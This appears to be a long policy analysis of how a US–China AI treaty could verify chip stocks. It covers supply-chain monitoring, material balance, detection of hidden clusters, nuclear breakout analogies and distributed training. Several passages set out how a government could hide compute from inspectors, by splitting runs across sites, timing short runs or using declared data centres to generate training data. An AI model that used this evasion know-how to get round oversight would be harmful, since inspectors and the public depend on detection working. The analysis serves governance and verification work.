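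Resident monitors, one from each bloc, would leave fewer gaps. Aarne and Petrie want them at the factories that make security processors for governed chips. They would also lock some machines there to the approved design, so that making anything else would need an inspector's authorisation. Negotiators could extend both measures to factories that make AI processors. But companies would worry about trade secrets, and a plant that makes hundreds of different products could not easily lock its machines to one.

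In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) describes a hypothetical system of overlapping checks. Instruments on the machines or their power supplies would measure production at declared fabs, while inspectors at the gates checked everything that left. Other inspectors would compare the building with its plans to look for hidden rooms, and compare purchases of materials with declared output. A fab that bought enough material for 30,000 wafers but reported 20,000 would have to explain the difference. These checks would work well against undeclared lines and falsified output, but less well against front companies, whose chips leave a declared factory openly and with proper paperwork. Inspectors would therefore also have to confirm who finally received the chips.

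Finding secret fabs would fall mainly to intelligence agencies. Baker proposes that they look for unexplained construction and suspicious equipment purchases. Inspectors could then demand access to a particular site. The history of nuclear inspections gives some reason for concern, because an early system designed around declared facilities repeatedly failed to detect secret ones, although other governments discovered the weapons programmes, or the countries running them abandoned them, before they produced a bomb. In three of the four countries where international inspectors investigated what proved to be secret nuclear sites, the leads came mainly or entirely from intelligence agencies. Uranium enrichment also scatters particles that inspectors can detect from some distance, and Baker knows of no obvious equivalent for AI chips.

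The chip supply chain is far more concentrated than that of nuclear materials, which helps inspectors. The model treaty from If Anyone Builds It would therefore monitor HBM, processor dies, packaging, testing and server assembly as well as EUV machines. It would also restrict sales of manufacturing equipment more tightly than sales of chips, in case a country joined the treaty, built up a chip industry and then left. If monitoring failed, the parties could ban new AI chips. Inspectors would still have to visit the factories to check that they weren't making AI chips, and the world would lose any legitimate uses of the new chips.

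Stockpiled parts are a weak point in all these proposals, because dies made before the deal would never pass through a monitored fab. Inspectors could compare old production and sales records with the baseline declaration, but Huawei's dies would not appear in any record filed under Huawei's name. Monitoring memory and packaging would give inspectors a second chance to catch the parts before they were assembled into chips. If a party had also hidden enough memory, inspectors would have to find the packaging plant to catch them.

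The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, is much more confident in its proposal *Plan A* that new production can be controlled. Astral Codex Ten, a blog whose author helped write the plan, calls control of the chip supply "easy" because so few companies design AI chips and so few factories make them. Under the plan, auditors would make sure that new chips went only to monitored data centres. The plan also assumes that 1.5% of existing chips stay hidden, and that these would take more than a decade to give their owner a decisive advantage. Any chips leaked from the factories would add to this hidden stock and shorten the time.

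According to Astral Codex Ten, the deal would stop being verifiable once better chips and algorithms allowed someone to train a dangerous AI on the kind of hardware a university owns. The plan is therefore to get what is needed from the deal within a decade or two. That limit depends on how many chips a cheat needs, but inspectors could lose track of chip production sooner. Scher and Thiergart warn that highly capable AI might help develop alternative ways to make chips. China's drive for self-sufficiency is a nearer problem. In February 2025, Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, told Xi Jinping that he was leading a network of more than 2,000 companies working to make China over 70% self-sufficient across the chip supply chain by 2028. If the network comes close to that goal, foreign suppliers' records will cover much less of Chinese production, and American inspectors will need access to Chinese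 toolmakers and memory plants as well as the fabs.

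## How much compute could stay hidden

A deal on jointly held keys would probably begin with a baseline declaration. Each government would list the AI chips under its control, giving each chip's model, serial number, owner and address, and whether it was running, in storage or broken. The other government would check the list against chip makers' shipping records, customs data and company accounts, then send inspectors to look at a sample of the chips.

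Nuclear inspectors distinguish between a correct declaration, in which every listed item is in its listed location, and a complete one, which leaves nothing out. Random sampling is a good test of correctness. If a site lists 100,000 chips and 1% of them are missing, an inspector who picks 300 serial numbers at random and asks to see those chips has a 95% chance of finding at least one missing (1 − 0.99^300). But sampling can't test whether the list is complete, because the inspector can only pick chips that are on it.

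This is why Aarne and Petrie can expect a census to cover nearly all chips and still doubt that a government could prove it had no secret data centre. Visits to listed buildings would not provide that proof, however many there were, because a secret data centre would not be listed.

Some chips would be awkward to list. Harack (2025) warns in the Oxford report *Verification for International AI Governance* that detailed rules for mobile AI devices in sensitive areas such as weapons face severe political obstacles. An air force is unlikely to let a rival's inspectors open its drones. A deal could exempt drone chips because they are weak by data centre standards, but inspectors would then have to trust the air force's count when subtracting them from the national total.

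### Counting what should exist

Since inspectors can't sample hidden chips, they would have to estimate them by subtraction. The nuclear version of this method is called material balance:

unaccounted for = produced or imported − destroyed − located

Nvidia's check of the cloud company Megaspeed illustrates the problem on a small scale. Megaspeed had imported 136,000 GPUs, and the check located 86,000. Comparing those totals left 50,000 GPUs unaccounted for but couldn't show where they had gone.

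The inputs are much less certain for a whole country. The table gives rough uncertainty ranges for the chips in China at the end of 2025. The central figures come from Epoch AI, except those for Huawei's domestic competitors, which come from ChinaTalk. The smuggling range is also Epoch AI's. The other ranges are assumptions. The range for legal imports is 10% either side of the central figure. For Chinese chips, the high figure is twice the low one, a typical spread in Epoch AI's sales estimates.

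| Chips in China (H100e) | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign chips bought legally | 360,000 | 400,000 | 440,000 |
| Huawei | 500,000 | 700,000 | 1 million |
| Other Chinese makers | 140,000 | 200,000 | 280,000 |
| Smuggled | 290,000 | 660,000 | 1.6 million |

The four central estimates add up to 1.96 million H100e. If their errors are independent, the total is probably between about 1.5 million and 3 million. Adding up the low and high columns would exaggerate the uncertainty, because the four estimates are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction.

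Suppose that Beijing declares 1.7 million H100e, that inspectors find all of them, and that owners have scrapped another 120,000 that failed, about 6% of the stock. The central estimate would then leave 140,000 H100e unaccounted for, with a range from minus 300,000 to 1.2 million. A negative number would mean that China had declared more chips than foreign estimates had suggested it had.

These figures could come from a government that had 1.82 million H100e and declared them all, but appears to be hiding some only because foreign analysts slightly overestimated smuggling. They could also come from a government that had 2.82 million and is hiding a million. Inspectors would see the same declaration and the same chips in both cases.

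The United States would have the same difficulty on a larger scale. Seven American companies held about 15.6 million H100e at the end of 2025, so a clerical error of 1% would leave 156,000 unaccounted for, more than the central gap in the Chinese example. Such errors are easy to make because some chips will be in transit, under repair, or held by a bankrupt company's creditors on the day of the count. The two sides may also convert the same chip into H100e differently.

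The H200s reportedly stored in Hong Kong would be an immediate problem. They reportedly number 600,000, but Nvidia's sales would account for only about 120,000, so the balance could be wrong by 480,000 chips until someone reconciled the two figures. A sensible deal would therefore give each side some months to correct its first declaration without penalty.

Chips are easier to account for than plutonium in one respect, because they are separate objects with serial numbers. Nvidia should know how many it has made. If owners in every country declared their Nvidia chips, the number of serial numbers still missing would be an upper limit on the number of hidden chips. Inspectors could then replace the smuggling estimate, which has by far the widest range in the table, with a count. That would reduce the uncertainty in China's total from about 1.5 million H100e to about 500,000. The count would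 require help from many smaller owners outside the US and China, who held roughly 2.6 million H100e and whose records are uneven.

Most of the remaining uncertainty would come from Huawei. Its production records are in China, and outside estimates of how many processor dies TSMC made for it still differ by up to a million. Factory inspectors could count only the chips made after inspections began.

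Harack argues that governments can make later verification cheaper through research and policy now. Recording chip shipments by serial number seems an obvious place to start, because it requires no trust between the parties, and records made before anyone expects a deal are harder to dismiss as propaganda.

### North Korea's first declaration

The most relevant nuclear case is North Korea, where inspectors found a discrepancy in the country's declaration within months and never resolved it. In May 1992, North Korea gave the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) its first inventory of nuclear material. It admitted to separating less than 100 grams of plutonium, in a single operation in 1990. Inspectors took samples at the Yongbyon nuclear complex, and their laboratories found signs that North Korea had separated plutonium several times over about three years.

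The samples showed that the declared history was wrong, but not how much plutonium was missing. It might have been grams, which would hardly have mattered, or kilograms, which might have been enough for a bomb. American satellite photographs showed two undeclared sites that seemed to hold nuclear waste, and samples from the waste could have narrowed the range. North Korea said the sites were military and refused to let inspectors in. About two weeks after the IAEA formally demanded access in February 1993, North Korea announced that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

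North Korea suspended its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in June 1993. Its 1994 deal with the United States froze its plutonium programme but postponed a full accounting of past production for years, and that accounting never took place. The United States had accepted an unexplained gap in exchange for stopping new production.

An AI deal might end in a similar bargain, though its inspectors would have worse evidence. Plutonium and its waste carry a chemical record of when they were separated, while a chip has only a serial number and perhaps an error log, which inspectors can't read unless they have the chip. The first chip accounts would also contain far more innocent errors than North Korea's single page of plutonium accounts, so negotiators would need to agree beforehand on how large a gap justified a demand for access. The IAEA has such a threshold for plutonium, 8 kilograms,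 based on what a first bomb might take, but no equivalent exists for compute.

### Following the chips or searching for buildings

Researchers disagree about how to look for hidden compute. Baker would leave the search for secret sites mainly to intelligence agencies. Scher and Thiergart would put more effort into tracking chips through the supply chain than into searching for hidden data centres. They think covert data centres may be hard to detect, and that better distributed training methods will let many sites work as one, so there may be no single large building to find.

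The United Nations' advisory brief *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) describes two ways to use compute for verification, controlling where the hardware goes and modifying its design, and says they can be combined. Only the first helps much with chips already sold without governance mechanisms, and it can't trace chips that went missing years ago. A deal would therefore need both records of where chips went and a search for the missing ones.

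Other researchers have sketched a system of six largely independent layers, each of which could in principle verify compliance by itself. One layer consists of security features inside the chips, two use separate monitoring devices, and three rely on people, for instance through whistleblower programmes. If each layer had a 50% chance of catching a violation, all six would miss it only 1.6% of the time (0.5^6). But the chip features and monitoring devices work only on equipment that inspectors can reach. Only the three human layers could detect a hidden stock of ungoverned chips, and at the same odds they would all miss it 12.5% of the time. The true odds are unknown, and a government that vets its staff carefully would weaken all three human layers at once.

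The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, written for MIRI, would make hidden chips easier to find by requiring owners to move any group of chips larger than 16 H100e into monitored facilities. The 15.6 million H100e held by the seven American companies would fit into 156 sites of 100,000 each, few enough for every site to have resident inspectors. If inspectors found 500 H100s in an unlisted building, they wouldn't have to work out what the chips had been computing, because keeping them there would already be a violation.

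Universities and small companies would bear much of the inconvenience, because many of them own a few dozen chips and would have to move them or rent capacity instead. The legal limit is also far below anything a foreign government could detect, since sixteen H100s with their servers and cooling draw about 22 kilowatts, as much as 20 American homes. Each government would therefore have to enforce the limit on its own citizens. The limit that matters between the governments is the size at which a hidden cluster becomes noticeable.

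### What a hidden cluster would show

An H100 draws 700 watts, and the rest of the server, the network and the cooling roughly double that. A cluster of 1,000 H100s therefore needs about 1.4 megawatts, a cluster of 10,000 needs 14 megawatts, and a cluster of 100,000 needs 140 megawatts, about as much as 115,000 American homes. The table gives a rough judgement of what each method could show about clusters of these sizes.

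| Method | 1,000 chips | 10,000 chips | 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier records | Lost among ordinary errors | A conspicuous order if the records are good | Hard to miss in good records |
| Power and heat | Similar to many ordinary buildings | A large user, but not a rare one | Among the largest users in most cities |
| Satellite images | Little to see | Power and cooling equipment, with no clear purpose | Major construction, a substation and a cooling plant |
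| Challenge inspection | Needs an exact address | Needs a good lead | Can work from a shortlist |
| Intelligence and whistleblowers | Perhaps dozens of people know | Probably hundreds know | Probably thousands know |

Nobody seems to have measured how often any of these methods detects an AI data centre that a government is trying to hide. The closest evidence is an estimate for sites that mostly weren't hidden. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) compiled public data on more than 500 AI supercomputers from 2019 to 2025, counting any that began operating with at least 1% of the leading system's performance at the time. The researchers compared the total with chip production and sales, and estimated that they had captured only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity.

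That is a poor result for open sources, given that many of the owners were companies with reasons to advertise. Coverage has improved since, although Epoch AI's public map of large sites still includes less than half of the world's AI compute. Neither figure measures how often hidden sites would be detected, because researchers often know that a data centre exists without being able to document its chips, and intelligence agencies have sources that researchers lack.

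Supplier records work best for chips bought through normal channels. A hidden cluster also needs servers, networking equipment, transformers and cooling plant, and the companies that sell these keep records too. An order for 12,500 eight-chip servers, enough for 100,000 chips, would be hard to overlook in honest accounts, but an order for 125 servers would be easy to miss. Known smuggling cases are a poor guide to the quality of existing records, because Epoch AI had to guess what share of diversion investigators notice.

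Hidden chips would still need power, but their consumption would be easy to miss in national figures. China uses about 10 trillion kilowatt-hours of electricity a year, and a cluster of 100,000 H100s would use about 1.2 billion, or 0.012%. Inspectors would need records for individual sites, and Chinese state-owned companies hold most of these. A treaty could give inspectors access, but they would then have to judge whether the records were genuine.

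Nearly all the electricity a chip uses becomes heat, and infrared sensors can detect the exhaust from a large cooling plant. But they can't distinguish a hall of AI chips from one that stores video or processes bank payments. A cluster of 10,000 chips would be hard to identify because many legitimate buildings look the same to the sensors. A cluster of 1,000 chips would fit in about 30 server racks and use no more power than some hospitals and office blocks.

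Satellite images are most useful during construction, when analysts can compare pictures taken months apart and see power lines and cooling equipment being installed. Leading AI supercomputers now have more than 100,000 chips and use as much power as a medium-sized city, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers*. Analysts would probably notice a new site on that scale, but the pictures might not show whether it held AI chips, in which case someone would have to go inside to check.

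**Challenge inspections** let one side demand access to an undeclared site at short notice. Inspectors could identify AI servers within minutes of entering the right building, but they would first have to choose which buildings to visit. New START, the last nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, allowed each side 18 on-site inspections a year. If a cluster were in one of 1,000 equally suspicious buildings, 18 visits would have a 1.8% chance of finding it. If power records and satellite images narrowed the list to 50, the chance would rise to 36%.

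Governments have been reluctant to demand inspections even where a treaty allows them. The Chemical Weapons Convention has provided for challenge inspections since 1997, and in its first 25 years no member requested one. A government that accuses another of cheating risks embarrassment if it is wrong, and may reveal where its information came from if it is right. Inspections might become routine if each side had a fixed number to use every year, was expected to use them all, and didn't have to make an accusation to do so.

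**Intelligence and whistleblowers** become more useful as a project grows, because more people know about it. Suppose each person who knows has a 0.1% chance each year of informing the other side. The chance that at least one person does so in a year is then 18% with 200 people and 86% with 2,000. The 0.1% is invented, and the calculation assumes that people decide independently, which is doubtful when they all work for the same security service. Still, a project with 100,000 chips needs engineers, builders, electricians and guards, and their families will notice their absence.

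A hidden project also becomes more likely to be discovered the longer it runs. If the yearly chance of discovery is 20%, a project has an 11% chance of staying secret for ten years, compared with 60% if the yearly chance is 5%. The case for relying on intelligence depends on which of these rates is closer to the truth, and neither government is likely to publish its estimate. The Institute for Progress (IFP) recommends that American intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor AI compute that don't depend on a treaty. That seems worth doing early, if only to learn how much they can detect.

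### What Plan A expects to find

The most explicit estimates of how much compute could stay hidden come from Plan A, a scenario that Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project published in *AI 2040* in July 2026. In the scenario, a US–China deal delays superintelligence until 2040. *AI 2040* calls Plan A a recommendation rather than a prediction, and assumes that the American government makes good decisions throughout, while China cheats when it benefits from cheating.

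Plan A would trace existing chips through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC, then move them to licensed data centres, which Astral Codex Ten calls "whitesites". Each side's auditors could enter the other's whitesites, install monitoring equipment and check it for tampering. The equipment would take one or two years to get ready. According to the summary of Kokotajlo's views in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, it would add perhaps 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data centre, which is at the low end of what Cankaya hopes for.

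Many of the new sites would be abroad. In Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, the United States puts nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, and in the 80,000 Hours summary, China builds in Canada. The main purpose is to put each country's new chips within its rival's reach if the deal collapses. Building abroad would also make hidden chips easier to find, because a large new AI data centre in Nevada or Guizhou would be much harder to explain.

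Published figures for the share of compute that this system would track seem to disagree. Astral Codex Ten reports that the forecasters expect to find 98.5% of existing chips, which leaves 1.5%. Other discussions of the plan use 0.1% as the share that might escape monitoring. The 80,000 Hours summary gives another figure, from Kokotajlo, that about 99% of AI-relevant compute is in large data centres that governments could declare.

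The original estimate, from the plan's supplement on covert projects, is that China could acquire "between 0.1% and 1.4% (80% CI)" of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. This assumes that the United States carries out the plan competently and that China runs a competent diversion effort beginning a year before the deal. The 80% confidence interval (CI) means the forecasters see a one in five chance that the true figure is outside the range. A reader quotes the estimate in the discussion under *Additional research for Plan A*.

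So 0.1% is the optimistic end of the interval, and the 1.5% in Astral Codex Ten is probably the pessimistic end, rounded up. The 99% is the share of compute in places where an honest government could easily declare it, so it doesn't measure how much a dishonest government would leave out.

Plan A's scenario has about 200 million H100e in the world at the start of 2029, according to AI Futures Project. If the deal starts with that total, the interval for hidden compute runs from 200,000 to 2.8 million H100e, with a quoted median of 1.5 million, or about 0.75% of the total. In one branch of the scenario, a secret Chinese project has only about 500,000, or 0.25%.

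The estimate depends on the phrase "unambiguous evidence". American officials might suspect a diversion long before they could prove it, as inspectors did in North Korea. The interval includes chips they suspected had been diverted but couldn't locate. The median also doesn't account for what happens later. One of the plan's authors replied to the reader that the 1.5 million figure did not allow for detection.

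The forecasters are hopeful but vague about later detection. In their scenario, lie detectors and better monitoring make them very confident by 2040 that no secret project exists. Without that technology they are less sure, but still think it very likely that somebody would discover a project with 500,000 H100e. Another participant in the same discussion put the chance that espionage would uncover a covert project at over 70%, but for a scenario in which governments had dismantled the chip industry. None of these estimates is based on a test. In *Additional research for Plan A*, the forecasters say that members of the team had different intuitions about covert projects and that they remain substantially uncertain.

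A larger problem is that the supplement's interval is a share of the world's compute, not China's. Astral Codex Ten treats it as a share of China's when it concludes that Washington could be confident that at least 98.5% of China's chips were in whitesites. At the end of 2025, chips inside China made up about 9% of the world total. If that were still true when the deal began, 1.4% of the world's compute would be about 16% of China's, and Washington could be confident of only about 84%. Even at the median of 0.75%, China would have hidden about a twelfth of its compute.

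The share also depends on when the deal begins. Epoch AI's central estimate of the chips already smuggled into China is 660,000 H100e, which was about 3% of the world's compute at the end of 2025 and more than twice the top of Plan A's interval. In the scenario for 2029, the same chips would be only 0.33% of the world's compute, because the total would have grown to 200 million H100e. If the deal were signed in early 2027, many of the smuggled chips would have to be found to bring the hidden share down to 0.33%.

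## How hidden chips become a breakout

The danger of a hidden stock of chips depends on what its owner could do with it before the other side found out and responded. Negotiators assessed the same kind of risk from Iran's nuclear programme with a single number, the breakout time. AI researchers have borrowed the term, but only some of the reasoning behind it applies to chips.

### The one-year target for Iran

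In nuclear policy, breakout time usually means the time a country would need to produce enough weapons-grade material for one bomb. The IAEA's official measure of "enough" is a significant quantity, the approximate amount of material from which it can't rule out someone making a nuclear explosive. For highly enriched uranium, this is 25 kilograms of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains the chain reaction. The figure allows for material lost in manufacturing.

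How fast a country can break out depends on its centrifuges, which spin uranium gas to concentrate the uranium-235, and on how far it has already enriched its stock. Enriching uranium to 20% takes about 90% of the effort of reaching weapons grade, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran’s Nuclear Program* (2020). In 2013 Iran had about 200 kilograms of uranium gas enriched to 20% and more than 10,000 working centrifuges, which put its breakout time at two to three months.

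The 2015 nuclear deal limited Iran to enriching uranium with 5,060 of its oldest centrifuges and to a stockpile of 300 kilograms of uranium gas enriched to 3.67%. These limits lengthened Iran's breakout time to about a year and were supposed to keep it there for at least a decade. The year was meant to give other countries time to respond, according to a former White House official cited in the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026). The United States left the deal in 2018, Iran expanded its enrichment, and by March 2022 American officials thought Iran might need as little as one week to break out.

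Breakout time covered only part of the work of making a weapon. US intelligence thought building the device would also take Iran about a year, although it could do this while enriching the uranium. Breakout time also didn't measure intent. By mid-2020 Iran had cut it to between three and six months, yet the US State Department still saw no sign that Iran had decided to build a bomb. The Arms Control Association doubts that Iran would risk a war for a single untested weapon, which would be a poor deterrent.

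### No significant quantity for AI

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), also from MIRI, defines an equivalent breakout time for AI as the time a country would need to develop dangerous AI capabilities or carry out certain AI activities, probably in violation of an agreement. But it notes that governments have not agreed on which capabilities are dangerous. Until they do, nobody can say how much computation is enough for a breakout.

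The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues bans training runs above 10^24 operations. They deliberately set the limit low, and they concede that nobody knows what scale of training is particularly dangerous. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in early 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 operations, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10^24. Anyone can download either model. If exceeding the limit counts as breakout, several developers have already done it. The right threshold would also fall as algorithms improved, whereas the amount of uranium needed for a bomb is roughly the same as it was in 2015.

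*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes treating advanced AI chips like enriched uranium, but they seem more like centrifuges, because they do work without being used up. The product that accumulates is the model's weights. On this view, a country with a good model already has something like Iran's 20% uranium, because it can continue training that model instead of starting again. Starting from a model trained up to the draft treaty's limit would save only 0.2% of a run of 5 × 10^26 operations. But starting from a model that a company trained before the deal could save far more, and a census of chips would not count such models.

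AI chips, like power-station fuel, can be used peacefully until their owner diverts them. The IAEA estimates that turning low-enriched uranium into finished bomb parts takes three to twelve months, while highly enriched uranium metal takes seven to ten days. The agency uses these conversion times to decide how quickly its inspectors must detect a diversion. A data centre that already has fast links between its chips could stop serving customers and load a training program within hours.

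Negotiators might still want a breakout time for AI. A State Department official told the Congressional Research Service that Iran's breakout time had been "helpful in explaining the deal and selling it politically". For AI, negotiators would have to specify which model the breakout time referred to.

### The length of a training run

For a given model, the calculation is simple:

training time = operations required / (chips × operations per second per chip × utilisation)

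The largest published estimate for any training run as of September 2025 was 5 × 10^26 operations. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so they achieve only a fraction of their peak speed, called utilisation. If each H100e has a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second and utilisation is 40%, 100,000 H100e perform 4 × 10^19 useful operations a second and finish the run in 1.25 × 10^7 seconds, or about 145 days. With 660,000 H100e, the central estimate for the chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025, the run takes 22 days.

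| Chips (H100e) | 10^24 operations (the draft treaty's limit) | 4 × 10^24 (DeepSeek-R1) | 5 × 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 29 days | 116 days | 40 years |
| 10,000 | 2.9 days | 12 days | 4 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 28 hours | 145 days |
| 660,000 | 1 hour | 4 hours | 22 days |

As the column for 10^24 operations shows, a cluster of 100,000 declared legacy chips could pass the draft treaty's limit within a day, so monthly visits would be nearly useless. Inspectors would have to rely on network taps or slow links instead. A cluster of 1,000 chips would take about a month, so frequent surprise visits would have some chance of interrupting the run.

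The 22-day figure covers only one step and assumes that Beijing controls every smuggled chip and has joined them all into one working cluster, so it is not a forecast. In reality, the chips are of several models and belong to many owners. Running them all together would take about 920 megawatts, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor, if each used the 1.4 kilowatts that an H100 needs with its server and cooling.

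Experiments would probably add the most time, because developers try out ideas in many smaller runs before a big one. If the final run took a quarter of the project's computation (an assumption, since developers seldom publish the fraction), 22 days would become 88, and 145 days would become 19 months. A stolen training recipe would remove some of that work. The project would also need good training data and perhaps a few hundred experienced people, and somebody might notice them leaving known laboratories. After training, military users would have to test and adapt the model, though they could prepare for this during the run, as Iran could have prepared its bomb design.

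Licensed chips could help a hidden project. Modern training uses a lot of text that other models have written, such as worked solutions to programming problems. A declared data centre could produce this text while appearing to serve customers, so only the training itself would have to run on hidden chips. Inspectors monitoring the declared site for forbidden training might see nothing wrong.

The training run a cheat would need to match has probably grown since September 2025, because developers keep training larger models. A run ten times as large would take about 219 days on 660,000 H100e and nearly four years on 100,000 H100e. Better algorithms would shorten those times for a cheat who only wanted to reach a fixed level of capability.

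### Running a stolen model

If the owner of the hidden chips can steal a finished model, they need only one copy of the weights and no time for training. If the weights are a one-terabyte file, sending them over a 10-gigabit-per-second line takes about 13 minutes, and the chips could be running the model the same day.

The 660,000 hidden H100e could run roughly 6.6 million copies of a model that uses 100 billion parameters at a time. To produce one token (a word or part of a word), a model performs about two operations for each parameter it uses, so this one would need about 2 × 10^11 operations per token. Running models tends to use a chip less efficiently than training them, so this estimate assumes 10% utilisation. One H100 would then produce 500 tokens a second, enough for ten copies of the model working at 50 tokens a second each.

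The danger from several million copies of a model depends on what the model can do. If it could find serious software flaws, the copies could search a great many systems at once. If it were only as good as the models anyone can download, the owner of the hidden chips would gain little that it couldn't get from its licensed chips. An owner stealing a model would therefore choose one that the rules kept off its licensed chips. Encrypting the weights would make this harder, unless the thief broke into a governed device. For this kind of breakout, guarding the weights may matter more than finding the last few hidden chips.

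### Why strict rules make a hidden chip more valuable

Suppose the owner trains a new model on 660,000 hidden H100e, and the other 19.3 million H100e in the world at the end of 2025 are governed but can be used to train any model. The hidden chips make up 3.3% of the total. A legal project with 2 million H100e could finish in 100 days a run that would take the hidden project 303 days, even if secrecy caused no delays. By the time the hidden project finished, the legal one might have completed two more runs. Rodriguez and Cox, who summarise an interview with Kokotajlo about Plan A, report a similar conclusion, that a covert project using smuggled chips couldn't keep pace with the open ones.

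Now suppose that the deal allows governed chips to spend only a fraction r of their computation on frontier training. Nothing about the hidden chips has changed. If there are H hidden chips and G governed ones, the hidden share of the world's frontier training is:

hidden share = H / (H + rG)

Each additional hidden chip adds a full chip to frontier training, while each additional governed chip adds only a fraction r of one, so one hidden chip adds as much as 1/r governed chips.

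| Governed compute allowed for frontier training | Governed compute doing it (H100e) | Hidden share of frontier training | Governed chips needed to match one hidden chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 19.3 million | 3.3% | 1 |
| 10% | 1.93 million | 25% | 10 |
| 1% | 193,000 | 77% | 100 |
| None | 0 | 100% | No number is enough |

A limit on the size of each run has the same effect. The draft treaty limits each run to 10^24 operations, and the 660,000 hidden chips could carry out a run 500 times that size in 22 days. Even 10,000 hidden chips, which would be negligible in an unrestricted race, could exceed the limit in three days.

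This is a serious problem for the strictest proposals. The more a deal slows legal development, the fewer hidden chips it can tolerate and the better its inspectors have to be. A looser deal is easier to police but prevents less. Plan A proposes a compromise in which the ceiling on capabilities rises gradually, so a covert project would have to overtake a rising limit rather than the fixed one it would face during a complete pause.

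The table covers the case where the governed chips stay restricted after somebody discovers the cheating. Under an ordinary treaty, the victim could abandon the limits and use all its chips. Under joint key custody, however, firmware that lifted the limits would need both governments' signatures, and the cheat could refuse to sign. The victim would then have only its ungoverned chips until it could make more, unless the deal included an emergency unlock for governed ones. A government might be tempted to invent an accusation of cheating so that it could use the emergency unlock.

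### Breaking out in the open

A government that left the deal openly would rely mainly on its declared legacy chips, because its governed ones would lock when their last update expired. Plan A would eventually go further and let either government halt the chips at any time, according to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. In both designs, the balance after a breakout would depend on who had more chips that worked without the keys.

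At the end of 2025, seven American companies held about 15.6 million H100e, compared with about 1.8 million inside China. Neither side could really use its whole stock as a single cluster, but if both could, a run of 5 × 10^26 operations would take the American companies 22 hours and China eight days. Both times are so short that the time needed to connect the chips would matter more than the training time. The real advantage of having more chips would be the ability to train a model several times bigger.

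A lack of electricity would probably not prevent a breakout. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get?* considers a national project that pools American chips, and suggests expanding a site already under way, such as Abilene in Texas or Homer City in Pennsylvania, to 7.4 gigawatts. That would take about 2% of Texas's generating capacity or 6% of Pennsylvania's. Epoch AI expects chips to remain a tighter constraint than power for a while. At 1.4 kilowatts per H100, 7.4 gigawatts would run about 5.3 million H100s, a third of what the seven companies held.

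Destroying declared legacy chips would reduce this advantage. Suppose that both countries scrapped 95% of their declared legacy chips, but China had hidden all 660,000 H100e of its smuggled stock and the United States had hidden nothing. American companies would have 780,000 ungoverned H100e left, and China would have about 715,000, nearly all of them hidden. A buy-back that looked even-handed would have reduced the American lead from almost nine to one to rough equality. American negotiators would presumably want a good account of the smuggled chips before agreeing to a buy-back.

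### Cheating in secret

In a covert breakout, staying hidden matters more than having many chips. The other side can start responding to an open breakout on the first day, but it may not notice a covert one until most of the work is done. If 100,000 hidden chips need 145 days and the other side finds them on day 100, it has 45 days to act. This is probably why the US government long thought Iran more likely to make bomb material in secret facilities than in declared ones, although the Congressional Research Service adds that neither the US government nor the IAEA has publicly described any evidence of secret production. The one-year estimate of Iran's breakout time was based on the use of declared facilities.

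A shorter run also leaves less time for discovery. If a hidden site had a 50% chance of being found in any given year, a 145-day run would have a 76% chance of finishing undetected, and a 22-day run would have a 96% chance. The true risk of discovery is higher, because the building, chips and staff have to be in place well before the run begins.

Gan (2026) formalises this requirement in *Agreements Have a Clock*, an economic model of a pause in AI development. Unless the pause ends first, the leader must be able to detect a secret advance and restart its own programme before the cheat catches up. In Gan's example, a country six months behind a paused leader would need 12 months to catch up if it started cheating on the first day. Catching up takes longer than six months because the follower had been progressing mostly by learning from the leader, and it has less to learn as it gets closer.

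Both countries keep installing chips during Gan's pause, so the catch-up time falls to 8.6 months after a year and to 5.7 months after two. An inspection system that took ten months to detect cheating would be fast enough at the start but too slow a year later. Gan calls these numbers illustrative, and in the model an entire national programme cheats. A project with a few per cent of the country's chips would take longer to catch up. Still, the example gives good reason to doubt any deal that promises a fixed breakout time, as the Iran deal did for its first decade.

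### Splitting the run across many sites

All the training times above assume that the chips work together as one machine. Until recently, they had to be in one place to do that, because chips in a training run exchange results after every step. If they can be far apart, a cheat no longer needs a single building that uses as much power as a town.

Newer methods give each site its own copy of the model. The sites train separately for a while, exchange compressed summaries of what changed, combine them and resume training. Covenant-72B, a language model with 72 billion parameters, was trained this way with about 20 copies. The copies exchanged summaries every 30 training steps, and compression made each summary about 146 times smaller.

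With the same settings, the network would be a modest obstacle even for a much larger model. An uncompressed update for a trillion parameters is about 4 terabytes, and compression would reduce it to 27 gigabytes. A 10-gigabit line, which a business can rent without attracting attention, could send that in 22 seconds. If the 30 steps between updates took five minutes, sending updates would add about 7% to the training time, and receiving the other sites' results would add some more.

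The main doubt is whether the method works as well at frontier scale. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, published in July 2026, puts the largest successful decentralised run at about 0.1% of the scale of a frontier model, and even that run used proper AI chips. If a frontier run takes 5 × 10^26 operations, the decentralised run took about 5 × 10^23, which is half the level that the draft treaty would ban and 50 times the level at which a developer would need approval. Decentralised training can therefore already evade the approval rule, and would only need to double in scale to reach the ban. A thousandfold increase to frontier scale is much less certain, because copies of the model drift apart between exchanges, and a bigger run would need either many more copies or more chips for each one.

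Phones and home computers seem unlikely to help a government cheat on the deal. The same article cites Plan A's estimate that training one frontier model would take 5–10% of all the phones and computers in the world. No government could use that many devices in secret.

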